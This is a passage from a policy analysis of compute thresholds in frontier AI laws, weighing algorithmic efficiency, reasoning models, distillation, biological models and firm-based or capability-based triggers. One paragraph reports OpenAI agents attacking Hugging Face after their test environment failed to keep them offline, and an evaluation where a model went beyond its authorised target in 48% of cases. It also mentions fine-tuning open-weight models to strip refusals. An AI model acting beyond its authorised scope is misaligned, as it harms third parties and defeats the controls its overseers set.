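There are decent answers, though. The law protects statements made in good faith, so an honest error in a risk assessment shouldn't lead to a fine. Developers can reuse the system cards they already write, which limits extra drafting. Customers, insurers, prospective employees and foreign regulators also read the frameworks, and may distrust one that commits its developer to nothing. And a fine worth 40 minutes of revenue gives a developer little reason to rewrite its safety plan, although a lawyer may worry more about how the plan would read in a suit like Bonta's.

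Raising the fines alone would address the first objection but worsen the second, because a developer facing larger fines for breaking a promise has more reason to promise less. Minimum requirements for what a framework must contain would help with both. California has none beyond a list of subjects the framework must cover. The FRONTIER Act bill would let a federal official set minimum requirements, and New York's new office may be able to set some through its rules. Setting them would be difficult because officials would need to know what a good test for loss of control looks like.

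## Where training compute fails as a measure of risk

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, and the harm a model can do depends on much besides its training. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She also argued that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

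Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047, which set compute and cost thresholds, on 29 September 2024. He said focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous or more so, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount in *Beyond FLOPs*. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold of 10^26.

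Defenders of thresholds reply that new dangers appear first in the largest models, so a law that covers those models gives the earliest warning. The strength of that reply depends on how large each failure is and how long the warning lasts.

### Better methods need less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves with better network designs, training methods or data. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. With g = 3, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or 2.1 years.

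The table shows how long it would take before someone could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

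| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), data from 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4× | 20 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI's data from 2023–2025, median | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI's data from 2023–2025, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |
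| MIRI's overall expectation for the next year | 20× (80% range 2× to 200×) | 9 months (5 to 40) |

Epoch AI's best guess is that if training a model cost $181 million in chip rental at 2026 prices, training an equally capable one would cost about $18 million a year later and under $2 million a year after that. Such progress greatly weakens a threshold that nobody updates. Even at the slow rate of improvement, 3× a year, a developer could now use about 3 × 10^24 operations to match a model built with 10^26 operations and the methods of October 2023, when President Biden signed his order.

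Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls are unreliable. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. With only a handful of models at each level, the results can be absurd. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that month over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. More elaborate statistical models also have weaknesses. One from Epoch AI assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment, which Parker Whitfill argued could put the growth rate off by as much as a factor of nine. Developers also tune models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

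The causes of the efficiency gains are uncertain too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between them. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design could account for this, and thinks better training data explains much of it. Some of the gain may also come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. In one experiment, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments were several orders of magnitude smaller than that.

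If that pattern holds, it is the best reply to the efficiency objection. Methods that work best at large scale favour the developers with the most compute, so efficiency gains would improve the largest models at least as much as the small ones, and the largest would remain the most capable. But many of the harms these laws address don't depend on how a model ranks against others. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon can still do so when ten better models exist, unless defenders have used the better ones to counter the threat.

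### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 case

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

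A model trained with 10^26 operations of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training uses 1.01 × 10^26 in total, just above the American threshold. With reasoning methods, the developer could get a similar, no less capable model from 10^25 operations of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The total would then be 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninth of the threshold. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough figure and varies from test to test.

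OpenAI's flagship models followed this path in 2025. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For scale, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about eight points. The compute figures and scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Grade of estimate | Score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) |
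| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.7 (135.1–142.7) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

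GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 12 points higher, while GPT-5 used about three times as much and scored 24 points higher. Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 but has since raised that figure above the American threshold.

OpenAI opted for the smaller model because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, data and time than it had, and because it was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

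If SB 53 had been in force in August 2025, OpenAI would already have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. But the law requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so on the central estimate of GPT-5's training compute, OpenAI would not have had to publish one for GPT-5, its best model at the time. The estimate is speculative enough that the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, and outsiders would have had no way to determine which.

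Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this wouldn't last. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. In the example above, post-training would grow from 10^24 to 10^25 operations after four months and to 10^26 after eight, when it would cross the threshold on its own. Developers could sustain growth that fast only while post-training remained a small part of total compute.

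The prediction was right. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the number of operations. If the chips were Nvidia B200s running at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days and roughly 7 × 10^26 in three months. The model also ranked first on the capabilities index with 166 points, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

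The growth of reinforcement learning therefore opened a gap under the American threshold for perhaps a year, then began to close it as it continued. The failure was fairly mild because the rule counts post-training, and would have been worse if it counted only pre-training.

### Inference

Training compute does not account for what a customer does with the finished model. A model can perform better if it writes out longer reasoning, looks up documents, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer.

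Running a model many times on the same problem can greatly raise the chance that it succeeds. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The user must also be able to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy with a software exploit, which either gets into the machine or doesn't, but hard with a recipe for a pathogen, which someone would have to test in a laboratory. Inference compute therefore probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

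Repeated attempts take very little computation compared with training the model. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token. One hundred attempts of a million tokens each would take about 7.4 × 10^18, or roughly two millionths of what DeepSeek used to train the model. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 3× a year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. It bases this on the prices of open-weight models, which sell closer to cost because many companies can host them. At that rate, the budget for 100 attempts this year would pay for about 300 next year, even on the same hardware.

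*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold could become as powerful as those above it. Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve the problem neatly, because the count would then depend on how people use the model. The same weights could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

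Extra inference stops helping at some point, though, and according to the same work, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Raising such plateaus takes research. They can already be high, since results on one reasoning test kept improving through a 10,000-fold increase. A better reply is that inference also improves the models above the threshold, and their developers have the most chips to run them on. Again, this preserves the ranking without making the smaller model any less dangerous.

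### Distillation and open-weight models

Compute thresholds miss some strong models, such as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its estimated training compute is 58% of the European threshold and 6% of the American one. It still scores about ten points above GPT-4.5, which was released 11 months earlier and used about 65 times as much compute. The ranges around the two scores don't overlap. Kimi K2.5 scores roughly the same as Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute.

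Some of that advantage comes from inference compute rather than better training. Kimi K2.5 can think before it answers, whereas GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model. The training-compute estimates are also graded "likely", which means they could be off by a factor of ten. If Kimi K2.5 took ten times the estimated compute, it would be above the European threshold but still well below the American one.

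Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month lag that Epoch AI measures might be closer to eight months.

Distillation is one way that developers with little compute keep up, because a student model doesn't have to discover everything for itself. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek later distilled its reasoning model R1 into several models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with these results on competition mathematics (MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA):

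| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them would need about 8 × 10^20 operations, or 0.02% of what Alibaba had already used to train that model. That increase is too small to detect with any compute threshold near the frontier.

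The smallest student kept most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but less than half of its score on science. A student can keep one narrow skill with far less compute than a broad range of them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, which isn't enough to close a tenfold gap with the leaders, and that the savings for a single skill can be much bigger. This is a problem for a safety law based on training compute, because a model meant only for attacking software doesn't need broad abilities and may take much less compute to train.

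Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. Leading developers could slow such copying by holding back their best models or choosing their customers. A distilled model rarely exceeds the abilities of the model it learned from, so distillation spreads dangerous abilities more readily than it creates them.

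However, the copies arrive quickly. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important tests. Those tests weren't mainly about hacking, so they don't refute Amodei. Moonshot said K3 was still behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of GPT-5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*.

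K3's training compute isn't public, but it can be roughly inferred from the model's design. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If the experts hold nearly all the parameters, about 50 billion are active for each token, and pre-training would need about 330 trillion tokens to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. That is more than 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. K3 is probably not a frontier model under American law, even if it has twice as many active parameters, unless its training included an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

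### Small models in biology

Newsom's worry about small, specialised models applies most strongly to biology. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences needs no compute to learn unrelated subjects such as law or computer code. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 2% of the American threshold of 10^26. Researchers have since used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people. Evo 2's developers also left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, but the compute threshold didn't require that precaution.

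The state laws cover only general-purpose models, so lowering the compute threshold alone probably wouldn't extend them to this model.

Regulators who set a separate compute threshold for biological models have chosen different levels. Biden's 2023 order set it at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving models above 10^25 operations, or above a tenth of that, 10^24, if their training data is mainly biological. Evo 2 would exceed both biological thresholds, as would any future biological model trained with as much compute, whether it designed detergent enzymes or something far more dangerous.

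The laws' defenders can answer that specialised tools mostly help people who already know a lot of biology. A general model can explain each step to someone who doesn't, correct mistakes and perhaps operate the specialised tool too. SB 53 and its successors are aimed at models that give expert-level help, and the models best at that have been large. This is a decent reason to watch general models first, but a rule based on total compute does nothing about a trained biologist who uses a small model to design something that no general model could.

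### Large models that pose little danger

A threshold also catches models that need little attention. Current estimates put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 operations, but in late 2026 a criminal would learn little from it that a better, freely downloadable model couldn't provide. A developer that used as much compute today to train an equally capable model would have to produce a transparency report, even though the model would add almost nothing to the risk. This could happen because the developer used poor methods or because it trained the model on images and sound. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out, such training can take more computation than training on text alone, and it doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to an attacker.

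These false alarms will become more common if the threshold stays fixed, since many of the models that cross it later will be well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above the threshold could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules and burden a growing number of developers.

The harm from covering a harmless model depends on what the law requires. A small developer in California would owe very little paperwork for one. Complying with a law like SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, could have taken a firm months. Under a reporting law, officials' attention is scarcer than developers' time. If dozens of models a year come with similar documents, officials are more likely to miss the one that deserves a careful reading.

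Developers could also evade the threshold by stopping a training run just below it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that the resulting models might be more error-prone than if training had continued.

### Access, tools and safeguards

Two copies of the same model have the same training compute but can pose very different risks. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before releasing it to the public. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the model's system card. If someone stole the weights and ran them privately, nobody would be flagging users, but the model's training compute would be the same.

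Open-weight models can be modified without theft, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For Kimi K2.5, 1% would be about 6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly $100,000 of chip rental at 2026 prices, and removing refusals usually takes much less.

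Risk also depends on the tools a model has. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face in July 2026 only because their test environment failed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, so the model trained with more compute was safer on this kind of risk. This is a single test, designed by the company that sells both models, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that risk simply rises with compute.

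Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that training compute does not measure safeguards or access, and would leave both to the closer review of models above the threshold. This works for large models, but it gives regulators no reason to review a smaller model that has powerful tools and no safeguards. A skilled user can ordinarily run an open-weight model with both of these features.

### Whether new dangers appear first in the largest models

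Events in 2026 give the defenders' reply its best support. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with what the company classes as critical cybersecurity capability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It also came from a record training run. More broadly, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, where the developers with the most compute are. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

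The events of 2025 fit the reply less well. In January, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on some tests. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. If these figures are right, the new reasoning ability first appeared in a model below the American threshold and, within months, in one below the European threshold. For much of the year, the largest model was not the most capable. In August, GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with far less compute, and Grok 4, the largest known training run of that summer, scored slightly below GPT-5.

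The reply is therefore more convincing for rules that apply to developers than for rules that apply to individual models. OpenAI developed o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Astra. If one of those models triggers a requirement that OpenAI publish a framework, the rule still constrains the company to some extent when the next breakthrough comes in a smaller model. A rule that only requires a report on each model above the compute threshold can miss that breakthrough.

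Hooker's description of the relationship between compute and risk has held up well. That relationship changed within months in 2024 and again in 2025, and few people predicted either change in detail. Her conclusion that thresholds will fail to mitigate risk is harder to judge, because a reporting law doesn't mitigate much by itself. If the law's purpose is to alert officials to new abilities, it would probably have worked for Astra and might not have for GPT-5. Heim and Koessler answer such critics by calling compute thresholds "one tool among many." They consider the contest between compute and capability thresholds misguided, since a government can use both. That is reasonable advice, but the American state laws use no capability test to decide which models they cover.

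Newsom was right that smaller models can become as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, at least if general ability is a fair guide to danger. But the record does not yet show a small, specialised model outside biology that was dangerous before any large one. The models whose hacking skills alarmed Washington in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers with the most compute. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold, is less inconsistent than it looks, because a misplaced threshold does more damage in a law that can block a release than in one that mostly requires disclosure. SB 53 also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

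Even when a dangerous ability does appear first in a model above the threshold, the warning is short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability at the frontier will be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. A report on a model like Astra could give officials that much time to prepare hospitals, banks and software companies. After that, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability from a developer that doesn't have to report to California.

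## Keeping the line at the frontier, and the proposed alternatives

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because compute gets cheaper, so more firms can afford to cross it, and because training methods improve, so increasingly capable models stay below it. The improvement in training methods makes Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that legal definitions based on a fixed number of operations can last.

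Cheaper compute is a reason to raise the threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, as it has historically, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $181 million in 2026 will cost about $107 million in 2028. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, which is at the low end of the estimates, a developer in 2028 could match the resulting model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

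The largest runs are growing too. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in early 2023 and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, roughly 3.9-fold growth a year. The table shows where a threshold of 10^26 would have to move by 2028, depending on what lawmakers want it to follow.

| What the threshold should follow | Yearly change | Threshold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a training run | Raise by 1.3× | 1.7 × 10^26 |
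| The size of the largest run | Raise by 3.9× | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| A fixed level of ability | Lower by 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After two years, a threshold that tracked the largest training run would be almost 140 times as high as one that tracked the compute needed for a given level of ability. Whoever updates the threshold therefore has to decide its purpose. It must rise if the law is meant to single out the leading developers, and fall if the law is meant to cover models that can help an amateur build a weapon.

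### Who may move the threshold

California's legislature removed the attorney general's power to redefine large developers and kept that decision for itself. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

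The legislature can ignore the advice, and following it takes time. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold meant to track ability would be three times too high by then.

The EU has a faster procedure. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware leave it behind the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can designate individual models below it in the meantime.

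The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects smaller developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them, and it suits a law meant to track the largest training runs. But the official could not extend the rules to a leading model trained below the threshold, such as GPT-5, which was the best of its time and used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. States couldn't cover such models either, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own disclosure and audit duties. Only Congress, which has never passed a frontier AI law, could lower the threshold.

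In December 2026 the thresholds were still at their original values, 10^26 in California and 10^25 in the EU.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026 the company proposed a threshold of 10^25 in a framework written mainly for the federal government and summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would cover only companies that also earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

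The duties would be much heavier than California's. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risks and pay an independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports. They would also have to secure their whole development environment against both outsiders and their own staff. The government could block dangerous releases, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

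The money test in Anthropic's framework is also easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act bill's, which requires both revenue and spending. Birch, the invented start-up with almost no revenue, would fall under the framework in any year it spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, became the best-known opponent of the lower threshold. He favours light regulation and cited the success of China's Kimi K3 in July in arguing for it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

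On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. He also argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

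The factor of 100 is plausible but unconfirmed. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, used 50 times the proposed threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have used more. The size of the gap matters less than whether the bill also has a financial test.

Anthropic's statements suggest, but don't confirm, that the leaked draft kept the framework's money test. A spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". But Cimino also said the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Sacks discusses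 the compute threshold but not revenue or spending in the published accounts of his remarks.

If the draft has the money test, the objection mostly fails for now. A start-up could rent chips for a training run of 10^25 operations for about $18 million and would have no obligations until its AI revenue passed $500 million or its research spending passed $1 billion. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED. WIRED answered that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. That is true, but a company spending a billion dollars a year on AI can afford an evaluator.

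The objection is stronger for a successful software company that isn't trying to compete at the frontier. Suppose a firm earns $600 million a year from AI products and trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $36 million. Its model might be two years behind the best, yet the firm would have to run the same evaluation and security programme as OpenAI. More firms will be in this position as compute gets cheaper and AI sales grow, so Sacks has a point about what will happen "eventually". "Most of Silicon Valley" is still a large exaggeration, because most technology companies build on other firms' models and never train a model this large.

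Without the money test, Sacks would be largely right about the burden. Twelve developers had trained models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and any start-up with $18 million to spend could join them. A compliance team costing $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a firm that brings in $20 million a year.

*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, makes a different criticism, that companies already at the frontier can adapt to the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay a great deal to enter. It names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the only firms that currently meet both of the framework's tests. These are the same five that California's law very probably covers, although the compute threshold is ten times lower.

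The list is probably a little too short. Nvidia trained a model with about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024 and almost certainly spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. ByteDance and Huawei have also trained models above 10^25 and might qualify if they fell under American jurisdiction. Even so, when a law also has a money test, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds few firms. It mainly covers more models from the same firms, including efficient ones like GPT-5. The lower threshold is therefore better for such a law, at least while the money test excludes small developers.

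Safety advocates had other complaints about the draft. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would therefore need another act of Congress, while the bill would displace many state rules. This is an odd position for Anthropic, which said in 2025 that regulators should be able to update their rules as the technology changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws after the criticism.

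### A threshold relative to the largest run

Lawmakers could define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, so that they wouldn't have to amend a fixed number repeatedly. A regulator would collect compute figures from developers in confidence, take a tenth of the largest, and publish the result each January as the threshold for the year.

In August 2025, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, and would have narrowly covered GPT-5. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover about 15 new models a year, so the regulator's workload would also stay fairly steady.

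The main drawback is that the regulator would depend on figures that developers keep secret. If the largest run to date actually used 10^27 operations, the right threshold would be 10^26, but a regulator relying on public estimates would set it at half that. California couldn't calculate the threshold from the reports it gets now, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute.

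A relative threshold also makes one firm's duties depend on how much compute another firm uses. If a developer completed a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and no model with a public estimate today would exceed it, even though those models would be no safer than before. The rule makes sense for monitoring whichever models are newest and largest, but much less sense for monitoring every model that can do serious harm. Legislators could reduce the problem by keeping a model under the rules for a few years after it qualifies, but that would bring back some of the paperwork for outdated models that a moving threshold was supposed to remove.

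### Triggers based on the firm

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that rules for frontier AI should apply to organisations instead of individual models. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, as a possible trigger. They would keep rules on models and uses but make them less central, and would direct much of the regulation at a developer's procedures and activities.

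Such a rule would apply to any firm whose annual spending, including that of its affiliates, exceeded a legal threshold such as $1 billion. It would cover all of the firm's AI development, including small models with new abilities, models the firm uses only internally, and training methods it hasn't yet applied to a large model.

A threshold based on research spending would have covered OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when o1 and GPT-5 probably stayed below 10^26 operations but the company spent far more than $1 billion on research. A firm can stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run or improving its methods, but it can hardly run a frontier laboratory without spending heavily on researchers and chips.

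The drawbacks of a spending threshold come from having to define AI research. A carmaker developing self-driving software or a bank building fraud detection could spend $1 billion on AI without training anything that resembles a frontier model. A narrow definition would exclude these companies, but it would also make it easier for a frontier developer to classify its spending as something else. Auditors can at least check a company's accounts, while outsiders can't check most compute figures today.

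A spending threshold also misses efficient developers. Renting the chips for DeepSeek-V3's main training run would cost about $6 million at 2026 prices. DeepSeek spends far more on experiments and staff, but a firm that learns from other laboratories' published methods could plausibly build a strong model on a research budget of a few hundred million dollars. A purely entity-based rule with a $1 billion trigger would not cover such a firm.

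Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act bill combine the two approaches, so the compute test excludes carmakers and banks while the money test excludes small developers. This addresses some of the objections to each test, but it also lets a firm avoid the rules by falling below either threshold.

### Counting users

Ball has also drafted a statute that measures a developer's size by its users. It applies to developers with 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over the previous 12 calendar months. A user is a person who starts a logged-in session or makes a request through the developer's programming interface during the month. The count combines similar products, including those of affiliates under common control.

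The average delays coverage of a service that grows suddenly. A service that gained 60 million users in its first month and kept them would reach an average of 25 million after five months. The average also keeps one unusual month from moving a firm in or out of the law's coverage.

The number of users is easy to obtain, since developers already track it for their investors. But the definition of a user leaves out people who use a service without logging in, and it would probably leave out those who download an open-weight model and run it themselves, because they never connect to the developer's system. Even a complete count would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

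### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability-based trigger comes closest to what lawmakers are worried about. To write one, officials would have to go through several steps:

1. They name a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help.
2. They choose a test for it and a score that counts as dangerous.
3. The developer or an outside laboratory tests each model before release, and again after major updates.
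4. Duties begin when a model reaches the score.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes something similar for AI that automates AI research. Governments would specify thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks, and companies would have incentives to change course only after crossing one. This avoids burdening anyone before the danger appears, but requires a way to measure it.

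The second step is the hardest. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a model that is better at hacking. Officials would have to replace tests regularly and decide what score counts as dangerous on each new one. They would also have to decide how much to publish. Developers could train a model to score just below a published cutoff, but they can't plan around a secret one, like the National Security Agency's under the June 2026 order.

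A capability trigger needs some way to choose which models to test, because developers release thousands of small models and testing them all would be impractical. It also can't require precautions during training, because the model has no test score yet.

### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler, as described earlier, propose using compute to select models for testing and the test results to decide their developers' duties. The table shows how this rule and the simpler triggers would apply to four models. It uses Epoch AI's general capabilities index in place of the tests, with an arbitrary cut-off of 145. A real law would use tests of specific dangers, so the results only illustrate how the triggers differ. "Yes" means that the heavier duties would apply.

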